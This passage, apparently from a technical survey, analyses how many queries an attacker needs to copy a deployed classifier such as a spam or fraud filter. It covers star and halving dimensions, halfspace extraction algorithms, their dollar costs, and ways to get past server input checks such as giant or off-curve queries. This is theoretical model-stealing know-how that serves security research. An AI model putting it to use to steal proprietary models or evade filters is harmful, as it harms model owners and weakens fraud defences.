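The bounds so far apply to attackers who want to identify one member of a finite class exactly. For infinite classes and approximate copies, Wang and Dughmi ask when the number of queries grows only with log(1/ε), as it does for thresholds. They assume the attacker can draw unlabeled inputs from the real distribution, whatever it is. The attacker then only needs to get the labels right on a large enough pool of these inputs, because a copy that labels the whole pool correctly will, with high probability, have a small error overall.

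The attacker does not achieve this rate for intervals, even with freely invented queries, for the same reason that the narrow interval took about 500 queries. If the hidden interval contains just one of the m points in the pool, queries between the points rule out nothing, and finding the right point takes up to m − 1 queries. If real inputs are evenly spread over the pool, missing that point gives an error of at least 1/m, so the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/ε.

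When queries must come from the pool, the *star number* of the class shows whether this problem can arise. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, defined it as the largest s for which the class contains a central classifier and there are s inputs such that, for each input, another classifier in the class disagrees with the central one on that input but agrees with it on the rest. If the oracle answers according to the central classifier, the attacker must check the inputs one by one.

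Thresholds have a star number of 2. With one input on each side of the central cutoff, the cutoff can move past either input, changing its label without changing the other's. With three inputs, at least two are on the same side, and the cutoff can't pass the farther one without also passing the nearer one. Intervals have an infinite star number, because any number of inputs can each have a narrow interval that contains none of the others.

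Hanneke and Yang proved that a pool-based learner for an infinite class needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels to reach error ε if the class's star number is finite, and at least on the order of 1/ε if the star number is infinite. Reducing the error from one in a thousand to one in a million roughly doubles the number of labels when the star number is finite and multiplies it by about 1,000 when it is infinite.

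The star number doesn't determine how many queries an attacker who can query inputs outside the pool needs. Linear classifiers on two features have an infinite star number, but Wang and Dughmi prove that on the order of log(1/ε) queries on invented inputs are enough.

### A class that is easy to teach but hard to copy

The star number is closely related to teaching from a pool, so Wang and Dughmi also let the teacher invent inputs. Their *synthesized teaching dimension* is the number of inputs, chosen from anywhere, needed to determine the labels of a pool of m points, in the worst case over pools and labelings. As with the ETD, the labeling can come from outside the class. For linear classifiers on d features, this number is at most d·2^d once m is large enough, a bound that doesn't grow with the pool. For intervals, it is at least m − 1. Both results match how hard the classes are to copy.

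A third class breaks the pattern. Each of its classifiers has a boundary made of four straight pieces across a square: flat, up to a peak, down again, and flat. Points on or below the boundary get label 1. The classifiers are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the flat parts are slightly higher with each number. The peak also moves with each classifier, cycling through k positions within a block of k·2^k consecutive classifiers. For k = 4, the block contains classifiers 33 to 96.

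The pool has k points, one at each possible position of the peak. They all lie above the flat part of every boundary but below the height of the peak, so exactly one of them gets label 1. A teacher who knows that the target is classifier 54 needs only two queries at the left edge of the square, one just above the flat part of the target's boundary and one just below it. Only classifier 54 is consistent with both answers, so they determine the position of the peak. Wang and Dughmi prove that two queries are enough for every pool and every labeling, so the synthesized teaching dimension is at most 2.

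The attacker doesn't know where to put those two queries. It could check the possible peak positions one by one, which takes up to k − 1 queries, or find the classifier's number by binary search on the height of the flat part. But the peak moves every time the number increases by one, so the search gives almost no information about the peak's position until only about k candidates are left. Getting from k·2^k candidates down to k takes k halvings.

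Combining the two approaches doesn't help much either. Wang and Dughmi show that at most two such queries can replace any query to the classifier, and that after t of them, the chance of naming the right position is at most

(t + 1)/k + (2^(t+1) − 1)/(k·2^k).

For k = 1,000, an attacker who makes 250 of these queries has only about a 25 percent chance of finding the right position. If real inputs are spread evenly over the pool, choosing the wrong position gives an error of at least 1/k, so the number of queries needed again grows in proportion to 1/ε.

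The halving algorithm doesn't avoid this, because its bound includes the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers, and that logarithm is more than k here. The pool has only k possible labelings, so an attacker who could halve the number of labelings with each query would finish in about log₂ k queries. Halving the number of classifiers helps much less when all k labelings remain possible until near the end.

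### Halving the labelings

Wang and Dughmi therefore propose counting the queries needed to halve the number of possible labelings of the pool. *How Many Queries Are Needed to Learn One Bit of Information?* had introduced a halving dimension for other kinds of query and shown that lower bounds on halving also apply to learners who make random choices. Wang and Dughmi call their version the *synthesized halving dimension*. In it, the attacker must fix the queries for each halving in advance but may choose them from anywhere in the input space. These queries must leave at most half of the possible labelings of the pool, rounded up, whatever the answers are and whichever classifiers earlier answers have ruled out.

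If this dimension stays below some constant for pools of any size, an attacker can copy any classifier in the class with on the order of log(1/ε) queries. In the classes that Wang and Dughmi consider, the number of labelings of m points grows only as a power of m, so an attacker can identify the labels with on the order of log m halvings, each taking a constant number of queries. They conjecture the converse for infinite classes, that whenever on the order of log m adaptive queries can identify the labels of any m points, a constant number of queries can halve the possibilities.

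They prove the conjecture for attacks that are nearly as fast as counting allows. If log₂ m + B queries always suffice, for some constant B, the synthesized halving dimension is at most 2^(B+2) − 1. To see why, suppose N labelings are still possible. An adaptive strategy can distinguish them in at most log₂ N + B queries. The attacker asks all the queries this strategy might make in its first B + 2 steps, along all branches, at once. There are at most 2^(B+2) − 1 of these. The strategy's remaining steps can distinguish at most N/2 labelings, so at most N/2 can be left. For B = 1, which covers thresholds, the bound is seven queries, although thresholds need only one. The proof doesn't cover a class that needs 2·log₂ m queries.

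Wang and Dughmi also construct finite classes in which the set of possible targets is hard to halve at first, but the target is easy to identify overall. Each classifier has a secret group, one of n, and a secret member of that group, one of 2^n. Some inputs reveal whether a given group is the right one, and others reveal the bits of the member's number once the attacker knows the group. With n = 20, there are about 21 million possible targets. An attacker can find the group in at most 20 queries and the member in 20 more. But the early queries may each rule out only one group in 20, so eliminating half of the possibilities can take ten queries or more. As n grows, the number of queries needed for the first halving grows without limit, while the total stays below 2·log₂ m for a pool of m = n·2^n points.

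This doesn't disprove the conjecture, which is about infinite classes, and neither does joining all the finite classes into one infinite class. An adversary could build a pool with one input from each of m of the finite classes. The attacker would learn nothing useful about the other inputs from the label on one, so they would have to check them one at a time, as with the needle. A counterexample would need an infinite class where the early queries reveal little but the total number of queries still grows only with log m. Wang and Dughmi leave open whether one exists.

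## How many queries does a linear classifier take?

An attacker who can put any real number into any feature has a much easier task than one searching for a needle, because some input always splits the remaining candidates evenly. Suppose the classifier is a homogeneous halfspace, and 70 percent of the candidate directions w would give an input x label 1. Then only the other 30 percent would give label 1 to the opposite input, −x. As the attacker rotates x toward −x, the share changes continuously from 70 percent to 30, so it must be exactly half at some input along the way. Finding that input is difficult when there are infinitely many candidates in a space of many dimensions.

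Most algorithms for this class measure error as the distance s between the copy's weight vector and the target's, with both scaled to length 1. For small s this is nearly the angle between them in radians, so the two classifiers disagree on about s/π of inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. A distance of 10^−4 means about three disagreements in 100,000 inputs. The counting bound in terms of s is (d − 1)·log₂(1/(2s)), which is 1,217 queries for 100 features and a distance of 10^−4.

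### Two features at a time

The simplest approach is a series of binary searches. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) presents an algorithm designed for noisy answers, which reduces to binary search when every answer is correct.

The attacker starts with inputs in which only features 1 and 2 are nonzero. Their labels depend on the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and so only on the direction of (w₁, w₂), an unknown angle on a circle. Suppose w = (2, 1, 2)/3, which makes the angle about 26.6 degrees. The query (1, 0) gets label 1, so the angle is between −90 and 90 degrees. The query (0, 1) also gets label 1, which narrows the range to 0 to 90 degrees. The attacker then tests the midpoint, 45 degrees, by querying an input perpendicular to it, (1, −1). This gets label 1 because w₁ is larger than w₂, so the angle is below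 45 degrees.

Each further query is perpendicular to the middle of the remaining arc and cuts the arc in half. After k queries the arc has length 2π/2^k, and its midpoint is within π/2^k of the true direction. A precision of η therefore takes log₂(π/η) queries, rounded up.

The attacker then treats the direction (0.894, 0.447, 0) as a single feature and searches the plane it forms with feature 3. This search finds an angle of about 41.8 degrees, which gives w. The attacker needs d − 1 searches for d features. If both weights in a plane are zero, every query there gets the same answer and the search returns a meaningless direction. This is harmless because the target's weight is zero along every direction in that plane.

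Small errors in the early searches tilt the planes of the later ones. Chen and colleagues prove that the final distance is still at most 5(d − 1)η, whatever order the attacker combines the features in. To guarantee a distance of s, the attacker sets η to s/(5(d − 1)), and the total number of queries is

(d − 1) · ⌈log₂(5π(d − 1)/s)⌉.

For d = 100 and s = 10^−4, η is about 2 × 10^−7. Each search takes 24 queries, so the 99 searches together take 2,376, about twice the counting bound. Nine of the 24 queries in each search serve only to limit the accumulated error.

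Chen and colleagues describe the total as order d·log(1/ε), which leaves out the d inside the logarithm. The omission makes little difference when s is much smaller than 1/d. But if s stays fixed as features are added, the full formula grows as d·log d, while the counting bound grows only as d.

An offset adds one more search. The attacker can treat w·x + t as w·x + t·x₀, a homogeneous halfspace with an extra feature x₀ that the server always sets to 1. To get the label for any other nonzero x₀, the attacker queries x/x₀ and reverses the answer if x₀ is negative. For x₀ = 0, querying a very large multiple of x usually gives the right label. A halfspace with an offset on d features is about as easy to search as a homogeneous one on d + 1, as long as the interface accepts very large values.

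The distance is harder to interpret in this case. Krivcenko and colleagues show that small errors in w and t still mean few disagreements under a Gaussian distribution, but the converse no longer holds. Two classifiers with offsets so large that they reject nearly everything can agree on almost all inputs even if their weights are quite different, so part of the needle problem returns.

### Measuring every weight against one

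The older line search of Lowd and Meek handles offsets without any extra feature. The attacker needs one input with each label, such as a message that the spam filter blocks and one that it lets through, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Change the features of the blocked message one at a time to match the other message. At some point the label flips, and the feature f that the attacker has just changed must have a nonzero weight. This takes at most d queries.
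2. Binary-search the value of f to find an input almost exactly on the boundary. Since labels don't depend on the scale of the weights, let f's weight be 1 or −1. Moving f by one unit then puts the score one unit away from the threshold.
3. From this input, change another feature by larger and larger amounts until the label flips, then binary-search for the exact point. If the label flips after a change of 4, that feature's weight is a quarter the size of f's. Repeat for every other feature.

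Lowd and Meek prove that this recovers every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε, which is more than a good copy requires. A feature with a millionth of f's weight hardly ever affects a label, yet the attacker has to change it by a million units to see the label flip. If each step doubles the change, that takes about 20 queries before the binary search starts. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the total as order d·log(1/(aε)), where a is the size of the smallest weight relative to the length of w. The counting bound doesn't depend on a. To limit the number of queries, Lowd and Meek stop the search at a preset distance and set the weight to zero if the label hasn't flipped by then.

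The shortcut suits their purpose because, with real-valued features and a cost proportional to the size of each change, the lowest-cost way past a linear filter is to change only the feature with the most weight relative to its cost. A spammer therefore needs to know that weight accurately and can ignore the tiny ones.

### Keeping the version space in shape

In both methods, each answer narrows a single angle or weight. An attacker can also track the whole version space. For homogeneous halfspaces, this is a patch of the unit sphere, and each answer rules out part of it. If each query halved the patch and the patch stayed roughly round, about (d − 1)·log₂(1/s) queries would shrink it to a width of about s, which nearly matches the counting bound.

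Measuring the area of such a patch in many dimensions takes a great deal of computation, and halving the area can leave a long, thin sliver. The sliver may have almost no area, but the directions at its two ends are still far apart, so the attacker's copy may be far from the target.

*Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2015) dealt with both by replacing the patch with an ellipsoid. After each answer, a standard optimization routine finds the largest ellipsoid that is consistent with every answer so far and has its center on the sphere. Any query perpendicular to the center cuts this ellipsoid in half, so either label rules out half of it. From these queries, the attacker picks the one that lines up best with the ellipsoid's longest axis, so that the cut shortens the ellipsoid in that direction.

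The direction of the cut greatly affects the number of queries needed. Uncertainty sampling, a common alternative, queries a random input on the boundary of the current copy. This also cuts near the middle of the candidates, but in a random direction. With 25 features and a target distance of 10^−4, the ellipsoid method used less than 3 percent as many queries as uncertainty sampling.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured how fast their method converges but didn't prove a rate. Cutting the ellipsoid in half doesn't mean the next one will be half the size, because the version space extends beyond the ellipsoid and the next ellipsoid may lie in a different part of that space. In their experiments on random targets with 25, 50 and 75 features, the distance after m queries was about exp(−m/(2d)).

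Solving for m gives 2d·ln(1/s) queries. The logarithm is natural. Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote the result as about 2d·log(1/ε), and reading that logarithm as base 2 would raise the estimate by 44 percent. For 100 features and a distance of 10^−4, the formula gives about 1,840 queries, roughly 50 percent above the counting bound. At this rate, each query leaves about 61 percent of the version space, compared with 50 percent for perfect halving.

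*Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (Kelner, 2020) gives a version-space method with a proof. One query along each axis reveals the sign of that axis's weight. The target direction must then lie in a simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle, with one corner on each axis. Each later query cuts the simplex through the midpoint of its longest edge and all the corners not on that edge. The answer shows which half to keep.

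Every cut exactly halves the simplex's volume, but the simplex can become long and thin. The theorem that Kelner relies on therefore guarantees only that d cuts shorten the longest edge by 13 percent, whereas about d cuts would halve it if the simplex kept its shape. For 100 features and a distance of 10^−4, the proven bound is about 8,900 queries, nearly four times Chen and colleagues' bound. Both bounds hold on every run, not just with high probability.

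Chen and colleagues avoid slivers because each of their searches has an arc as its version space, and an arc has only length. In their noise-free tests, their method had a lower error than the ellipsoid method for the same number of queries. It also ran about a thousand times faster, because it stores only the two ends of an arc, while the ellipsoid method solves an optimization problem before every query. With 100 features, even a simplified version of that problem took 2 seconds after 1,000 answers and 14 seconds after 5,000.

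### Labeling a fixed set of points

If most real inputs lie very close to the boundary, as the payments near the bank's cutoff did, a copy at a distance of 10^−4 could still mislabel many of them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list this weak relationship between distance and agreement as a limitation of their experiments.

One solution is to keep searching until the remaining uncertainty is too small to affect any real input. Kelner shows that if every real input has length at most R and lies at least γ from the boundary, on the order of d·(log d + log(R/γ)) queries give a copy that makes no mistakes on real inputs. But γ can be arbitrarily small, and the attacker usually doesn't know it.

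A much older problem in computational geometry, called *point location*, leads to a bound without γ. The attacker has N points, wants the hidden halfspace's label for each, and may query any input, including ones outside the set. For each point x, the weight vectors w with w·x = 0 form a plane that separates the weight vectors giving x label 1 from those giving it label 0. The N planes divide the space of weight vectors into cells, and all the weight vectors in a cell label every one of the N points the same way. To label the points, the attacker must find the cell that contains the hidden halfspace's weight vector, which is the point location problem.

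With two features, the planes are lines through the origin, and one binary search over angles finds the cell. With d features there can be on the order of N^d cells, so counting requires order d·log N queries. Geometers took more than 35 years to come close to that figure. In the history that Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Point Location and Active Learning*, give, an early algorithm by Meiser needed order d⁵·log N queries, and by 2019 Ezra and Sharir had reduced this to roughly d²·log N. Hopkins and colleagues reached

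O(d · log²d · log(N/δ))

queries, where δ is the probability that the algorithm mislabels any point. A version that never makes a mistake needs slightly more than order d additional queries on average.

The attacker infers most of the labels without querying the points themselves. The attacker starts with a reference input r whose label is known and d perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_d. The label of v₁ − c·r shows whether w·v₁ is above or below c times w·r, so a binary search over c measures w·v₁ as a multiple of w·r. After doing the same for the other directions, the attacker can estimate w·x for each of the N points x with no further queries, because every point is a combination of the v's. These estimates determine every label except those of points near the boundary, where the estimate is no farther from zero than the possible error.

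If nearly all the points are near the boundary, the attacker can change the coordinates by applying an invertible linear map to the points. A matching map on w keeps every w·x the same, so the labels don't change. A suitable map spreads the points about equally in all directions, so no boundary can pass very close to all of them. Hopkins and colleagues prove that such a map exists unless some subspace of dimension k contains more than a share k/d of the points. If one does, the attacker can work within that subspace first.

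An earlier algorithm by Kane, Lovett and Moran also used this change of coordinates, but needed roughly d³·log N queries. Even well-spread points can all be fairly close to the boundary, so the attacker has to measure very precisely. Hopkins and colleagues found that when w·x is small for most points, w must be nearly perpendicular to most directions, so the attacker can ignore those directions and measure only the few others.

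More exactly, they show that for some number k between 1 and d, about k directions are enough to label a share k/d of the points. Ignoring logarithmic factors, each round takes k queries, and about d/k rounds label a constant share of the points. Labeling that share therefore takes about d queries, whatever k is. This has to be repeated on the order of log N times to label every point, for a total of about d·log N queries.

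To turn point location into an extraction attack, the attacker draws N unlabeled inputs from the real distribution, finds all their labels this way, and outputs any halfspace that agrees with them. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) states that for any distribution, if N is on the order of (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every halfspace that fits the sample has error at most ε. Substituting this N into the bound of Hopkins and colleagues gives on the order of d·log²d·log(d/(εδ)) queries.

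For 100 features and an error of 10^−4, N is about nine million if the constant in the formula is 1, and d·log₂N is about 2,300. But the log²d factor multiplies this by about 21 (with natural logarithms), and the theorem also has an unspecified constant, so it describes how the number of queries grows but doesn't establish that a few thousand are enough for every distribution.

The attack has to invent inputs to query, even though its purpose is to label real ones. Wang and Dughmi arrange points along a curve so that a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. A pool of such points is as hard to label as the narrow intervals were.

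### Attacks on trained classifiers

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the ellipsoid method on linear classifiers they had trained on standard datasets. The largest classifier, for handwritten digits, had 64 features. The attack got within 10^−4 of that classifier's weight vector in 900 queries, which would have cost $0.09 at Amazon's price. A classifier for breast cancer data took 400 queries, or $0.04. Every run finished in under two minutes.

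For 64 features and this distance, the counting bound is about 774 queries, so the attack on the digits classifier used only 16 percent more. At the rate that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured, it would have taken about 1,180.

These runs had an advantage over a real attack because each stopped when the copy came within the chosen distance of the true weight vector, which a real attacker doesn't know. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried stopping when the copy had changed little over the last several queries, and reported similar errors and numbers of queries.

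Lowd and Meek's line search, used as a baseline, took 189 queries on a wine dataset, 940 on breast cancer and 1,879 on digits. That was 1.7 to 3.2 times as many as Chen and colleagues' algorithm needed to reach a distance of 0.01. The line search's copies were also much less accurate, with distances of 0.071, 0.162 and 0.665. Under a Gaussian distribution, a copy at a distance of 0.665 would disagree with the original classifier on about 22 percent of inputs.

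The comparison is somewhat unfair to the line search, because Lowd and Meek didn't design it to minimize this distance. Their theorem implies that stricter settings would have produced closer copies but required more queries, and the line search already used more than the other methods.

### How close the bounds are

The table compares the methods for 100 features and a distance of 10^−4. All the totals are for homogeneous halfspaces.

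| Method | Number of queries | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting bound | (d − 1)·log₂(1/(2s)) | 1,217 | Proven minimum |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | 2d·ln(1/s) | about 1,840 | Measured |
| Chen and colleagues | (d − 1)·⌈log₂(5π(d − 1)/s)⌉ | 2,376 | Proven |
| Kelner | order d·(log d + log(1/s)) | about 8,900 | Proven |
| Lowd and Meek | order d·log(1/(as)) | depends on the smallest weight | Proven |
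| Hopkins and colleagues | order d·log²d·log(d/(εδ)) | constant not specified | Proven for every distribution |

For homogeneous halfspaces and Gaussian inputs, theorists have matched the lower bound up to a constant factor, and in this example a simple method with a full proof comes within a factor of two of it. This leaves little room for a better attack, and an owner can't count on theft taking many more queries than the bound.

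For arbitrary distributions, the best upper bound exceeds d·log(1/ε) by a factor of log²d and has an extra d inside the logarithm. The dependence on ε is settled, but the exact dependence on d, the number of features, isn't. In November 2026, Sharma still cited the 2020 result of Hopkins and colleagues for point location. The upper bound could be lowered, or the lower bound could be raised, since it comes from evenly spread inputs and some other distribution might be harder.

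Adding features does little to protect a linear classifier. With 10,000 features and a distance of 10^−4, Chen and colleagues' formula gives about 310,000 queries, and by the counting bound, no method can guarantee success with fewer than about 123,000. At Amazon's price, 310,000 queries would cost $31, and 123,000 would cost about $12.

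## What changes when one class is rare, inputs are restricted or answers are noisy?

The query totals given so far for linear classifiers assume that the halfspace is homogeneous, that the interface labels any input, and that every answer is correct. A homogeneous halfspace gives each label to half of all Gaussian inputs, so an attacker who samples them usually sees both labels within a few queries. A real fraud filter may reject only one payment in a thousand, its server may refuse inputs that don't look like payments, and its owner may falsify some answers. Any of these can make the number of queries grow at least as fast as 1/ε, instead of log(1/ε).

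### Finding the rare class

The minority share p is the probability that an input gets the rarer label. Suppose a halfspace labels Gaussian inputs by the sign of w·x + t, where w has length 1 and t is positive. Then p is the probability that w·x is below −t. If p = 0.001, t is about 3.09.

Among inputs of any one length, the minority inputs form a small cap on a sphere, and the attacker doesn't know where the cap is. If the target's direction is random, any typical input has a probability of about p of being in the cap. The first k queries therefore find a minority input with probability at most about kp, however the attacker chooses them. With p = 0.001, an attacker who has made 500 queries has at least an even chance of having seen only one label. Random querying does about as well as any other strategy and takes 1,000 queries on average to find a minority input. An attacker who tolerates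 an error ε larger than p can stop after about 1/ε queries and output a copy that always gives the majority label. Exploring therefore takes about min(1/p, 1/ε) queries.

Sending extremely large values, which found the needle in 30 queries, also avoids these extra queries if the server accepts such values. If the attacker multiplies every feature of a random Gaussian input x by 1,000, the score becomes 1,000·(w·x) + 3.09. The offset then hardly matters, so about 49.9 percent of such inputs get the minority label. If the attacker queries both 1,000x and −1,000x, there is a 99.75 percent chance that one of them gets the minority label.

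Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that the trick is fragile. In high dimensions, nearly all Gaussian inputs have about the same length. With 1,000 features, that length is about 31.6, and only about one input in a million falls outside the range from 28 to 35. If the server returns the majority label for everything outside that range, honest users will almost never notice, but every one of the attacker's giant inputs will get an uninformative answer. In the theory, this counts as noise at a rate of about one in a million, and it raises the number of queries needed for exploration back to nearly 1/p.

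Their algorithm works without giant inputs, and it allows the labels to depart from a halfspace in any pattern. Let opt be the share of inputs on which even the best-fitting halfspace disagrees with the server's answers. For Gaussian inputs, the algorithm outputs a copy with error at most O(opt) + ε, meaning a constant multiple of opt plus ε, after about

min(1/p, 1/ε) + d·polylog(1/ε)

queries, where polylog means some fixed power of the logarithm. Leaving aside some repetition, it works as follows:

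1. Query random inputs to estimate p to within a factor of two. If p is no more than a small multiple of ε, output the majority label for everything.
2. Query random inputs until one of them, x₀, gets the minority label.
3. Query inputs near x₀, of the form √(1 − ρ²)·x₀ + ρz, where z is a fresh Gaussian input and ρ = 1/t. Multiply each z by the label it produced (1 or −1) and take the average, which points roughly along w.
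4. Improve this direction in rounds. Each round queries inputs in a thin slab around the current estimate of the boundary and reduces the angle to w by a constant factor, using about d queries.

The third step works because most minority inputs lie just inside their cap. For p = 0.001, about two thirds of them have w·x within 1/t, or 0.32, of the boundary. About 53 percent of the queries near a typical minority input get the minority label, compared with 0.1 percent of random queries, so the attacker sees a nearly balanced mix of labels. Estimating the direction from random queries would take on the order of d/p queries, or a million for 1,000 features.

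If the rare class makes up one input in a thousand (p = 0.001) and there are 1,000 features (d = 1,000), exploration takes about 1,000 queries. The second term comes to about 13,300 queries if ε is 10^−4 and the polylog factor is a single base-2 logarithm, though the real factor is a higher power of the logarithm. The rare class therefore adds less than a tenth to the total. With 20 features, the same calculation gives about 270 queries for the second term, so exploration accounts for most of the total. Exploration also accounts for most of the queries when p is small enough, since finding a class that makes up one input in a million takes about a million queries.

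The error guarantee can be weak when one class is rare. A copy that always gives the majority label has error p, so O(opt) + ε is useful only if it is smaller than p. The algorithm's last step chooses among several candidate copies, and it is guaranteed only to pick one with at most 10 times the error of the best. When p = 0.001, the theorem therefore guarantees an improvement on the majority-label copy only if opt is below 0.0001. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a proof that reducing the multiple of opt to 1 is computationally hard for an attacker whose copy must be a halfspace, even with membership queries.

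An attacker who already has minority inputs doesn't need to explore. When the labels exactly follow a halfspace, one minority input is enough, as in Lowd and Meek's line search, and having it saves about 1/p queries. At Amazon's 2016 price, that is worth ten cents for p = 0.001 and $100 for p = 10^−6. When the labels can depart from a halfspace, Diakonikolas and colleagues need a number of minority inputs that grows as a power of log(1/ε). These must be random, because an owner could falsify all the labels around one particular input without affecting many others, but can't do this around most minority inputs unless opt is comparable to p. A fraudster with a handful of declined payments may have enough minority inputs for the attack, although they are hardly a random sample.

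An interface that rejects inputs of unnatural length thus forces the attacker to use queries to explore, but doesn't interfere with the rest of the attack. The inputs near x₀ have a length of about 31.6 and those in the thin slab about 31.8, so both would pass the check.

### When the server only accepts natural inputs

A stricter server might accept only inputs inside the region where real ones occur. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, study this restriction for inputs spread evenly over a ball. The attacker may query any point in the ball, but nothing outside it. They prove that label queries alone can't copy every halfspace to within ε unless their number grows at least in proportion to

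(1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)).

The hard targets are again caps, here the slices that a straight cut removes from the edge of the ball. In two dimensions the ball is a disc, and it has room for 18 non-overlapping caps that each contain a thousandth of its area. If the classifier gives label 1 in only one of them, each query checks at most one cap, and finding the right one can take 17 queries. The disc has room for 187 caps that each contain a millionth of its area, so reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the lower bound on queries by only about 10. More caps of the same volume fit around the edge when there are more features. With 20 features, the same reduction multiplies the lower bound by about 520, and with many features the bound grows almost as fast as 1/ε.

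An attacker is most restricted when only a pool of sampled inputs can be queried. Wang and Dughmi illustrate the difference with points on a curve, and a parabola makes it easy to calculate. Suppose every real input has two features, x and x², and there are 1,000 equally common inputs with x = 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. The tangent to the parabola at one of these inputs, x = a, lies (x − a)² below the curve, which is at least a millionth at every other input. Raising the tangent by slightly less than a millionth therefore puts only the input at a below it. If the classifier gives label 1 below this raised line and 0 above it, an attacker confined to the real inputs may have to check 999 of them to find the one labelled 1.

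An attacker who can query points off the curve needs ten queries. Where the first feature is 1, the height of the line is 1 − (1 − a)², plus the tiny amount by which it was raised. This height increases with a, so the attacker can find a by binary search on the second feature. For example, a query at (1, 0.75) gets label 1 exactly when a is at least 0.5. With finer spacing, an attacker confined to the curve needs on the order of 1/ε queries, and one who can query elsewhere needs on the order of log(1/ε).

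Both features of that query lie between 0 and 1, so a server that checks only the range of each feature will accept it. To block the binary search, the server has to check whether the second feature is the square of the first. In general, it has to check whether the feature values occur together, which is much harder than checking whether each value is plausible by itself.

### How large a pool can replace invented inputs?

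Real inputs seldom lie on a thin curve, so one might hope that a big enough pool would do nearly as well as inventing inputs. For homogeneous halfspaces and Gaussian inputs it does. Sharma notes that known methods need a pool whose size is roughly proportional to d/ε, and these methods use on the order of d·log(1/ε) labels. When one class is rare, the answer is quite different. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that an attacker with a pool of m Gaussian inputs needs about

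d/(p·log m)

labels, ignoring factors of log(1/p), to reach an error of p/2. With p slightly above ε, the bound is about d/(ε·log m). A passive learner needs about d/ε, so a pool of any ordinary size saves very little.

The attacker needs about d times the familiar 1/p queries for finding a minority input. The proof starts from the fact that a good copy would make minority inputs easy to find. If the copy's error is at most p/2, at least half of the inputs it assigns to the minority class belong there, so the attacker can collect d minority inputs with about 2d more queries. So if collecting d minority inputs takes many queries, making the copy must take many too.

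Collecting minority inputs takes many queries because Gaussian inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another. With 1,000 features, the angle between two of them is typically within about two degrees of 90. Finding one minority input therefore gives the attacker almost no information about which member of the pool to try next. The average of the minority inputs points clearly toward the cap only once the attacker has about d of them. An attacker who can invent inputs doesn't have this problem, because it can query close to the first minority input, where the pool has no points.

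To make this rigorous, Diakonikolas and colleagues also have to show that the many majority labels don't help the attacker. They prove that, for any k nearly perpendicular inputs, a random halfspace puts all k in the minority class with probability of only about p^k. An attacker who makes q queries and finds k minority inputs can have found them at any of "q choose k" sets of positions in the sequence. Multiplying this number by p^k gives an upper limit on the chance of success, and the limit is tiny unless q is at least about k/p. A larger pool contains more sets of inputs that are not nearly perpendicular, so the proof has to use a smaller k, which is why the bound is divided by log m.

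For d = 1,000, p = 0.001 and a pool of a million, the formula gives about 72,000 labels if the logarithm is natural and the ignored factors are 1, but those factors aren't close to 1. The proof sets k to about d/(t⁴·log m), and t⁴ is about 91 here, so k is below 1. For this example, the theorem therefore adds nothing to the number of labels needed for exploration. It describes how the number of labels grows for classifiers with far more features, and doesn't guarantee an owner that stealing this one would take 72,000 queries.

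Sharma asks which input distributions allow a pool, if it is large enough, to match invented queries. For a homogeneous halfspace only the direction of an input matters, and two conditions on the directions are enough:

- No plane through the origin contains a positive share of the inputs.
- Every range of directions, however narrow, contains some inputs if one also counts the inputs pointing the opposite way.

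Under these conditions, an attacker with an unlimited pool needs on the order of d·log³d·log(d/(εδ)) labels, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. This is only a factor of log d more than the point location algorithm that constructs its own queries.

Sharma's attacker runs a version of that algorithm. Whenever the algorithm calls for an invented input, the attacker waits for one from the pool that points in almost the same direction and queries that instead. An input pointing in almost the opposite direction also works if its label is reversed. The substitute can have the wrong label if the boundary passes between it and the invented input. The first condition limits this problem because it lets the attacker work out from unlabeled data how close the boundary is likely to come to any input the attack has to label, and then decide how close each substitute must be. Sharma also had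 to make the point location algorithm tolerate wrong answers near the boundary.

If either condition fails, there are distributions for which a pool attacker needs on the order of 1/ε labels even with unlimited unlabeled data, while an attacker who can invent inputs needs on the order of log(1/ε). The first condition matters because the boundary may lie along a plane that contains many inputs. Even the slightest tilt of the boundary then changes their labels, and no substitute from outside the plane is close enough to detect every possible tilt. Points on a curve violate the second condition because they leave most directions empty.

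Ordinary data often fail both conditions. In a spam filter that counts words, when many messages lack the same word, they all lie on one plane, and many directions never occur because counts can't be negative. Sharma's guarantee therefore doesn't cover such a filter, though it may still be easy to copy from real messages.

For general halfspaces, the corresponding conditions are that inputs can occur everywhere and that no plane contains a positive share of them. Gaussian inputs meet these conditions. This is compatible with the lower bound of about d/(ε·log m) because that bound depends on the pool size m. According to Sharma, the two results together imply that an attacker who uses so few labels on the hard targets must search a pool that grows exponentially with 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent, so finding a natural input in the right place can take impractically long.

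An attacker also cannot choose in advance a pool size that is sufficient for every distribution that meets the conditions. Suppose the attacker plans to look at a million unlabeled inputs. Sharma constructs a distribution in which all but one input in 100 million fall into small clusters, arranged so that a label from one cluster gives almost no information about the others. The remaining inputs are Gaussian and supply all the directions missing from the clusters. There is at least a 99 percent chance that the attacker's million inputs contain none of these Gaussian inputs, and any attacker who succeeds two thirds of the time on every target then needs at least 1/(10ε) labels. For ε = 10^−5, that is 10,000 labels. For a larger pool, the construction makes the Gaussian inputs rarer. Because the distribution depends on the pool size, the result doesn't produce one distribution that defeats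 every finite pool.

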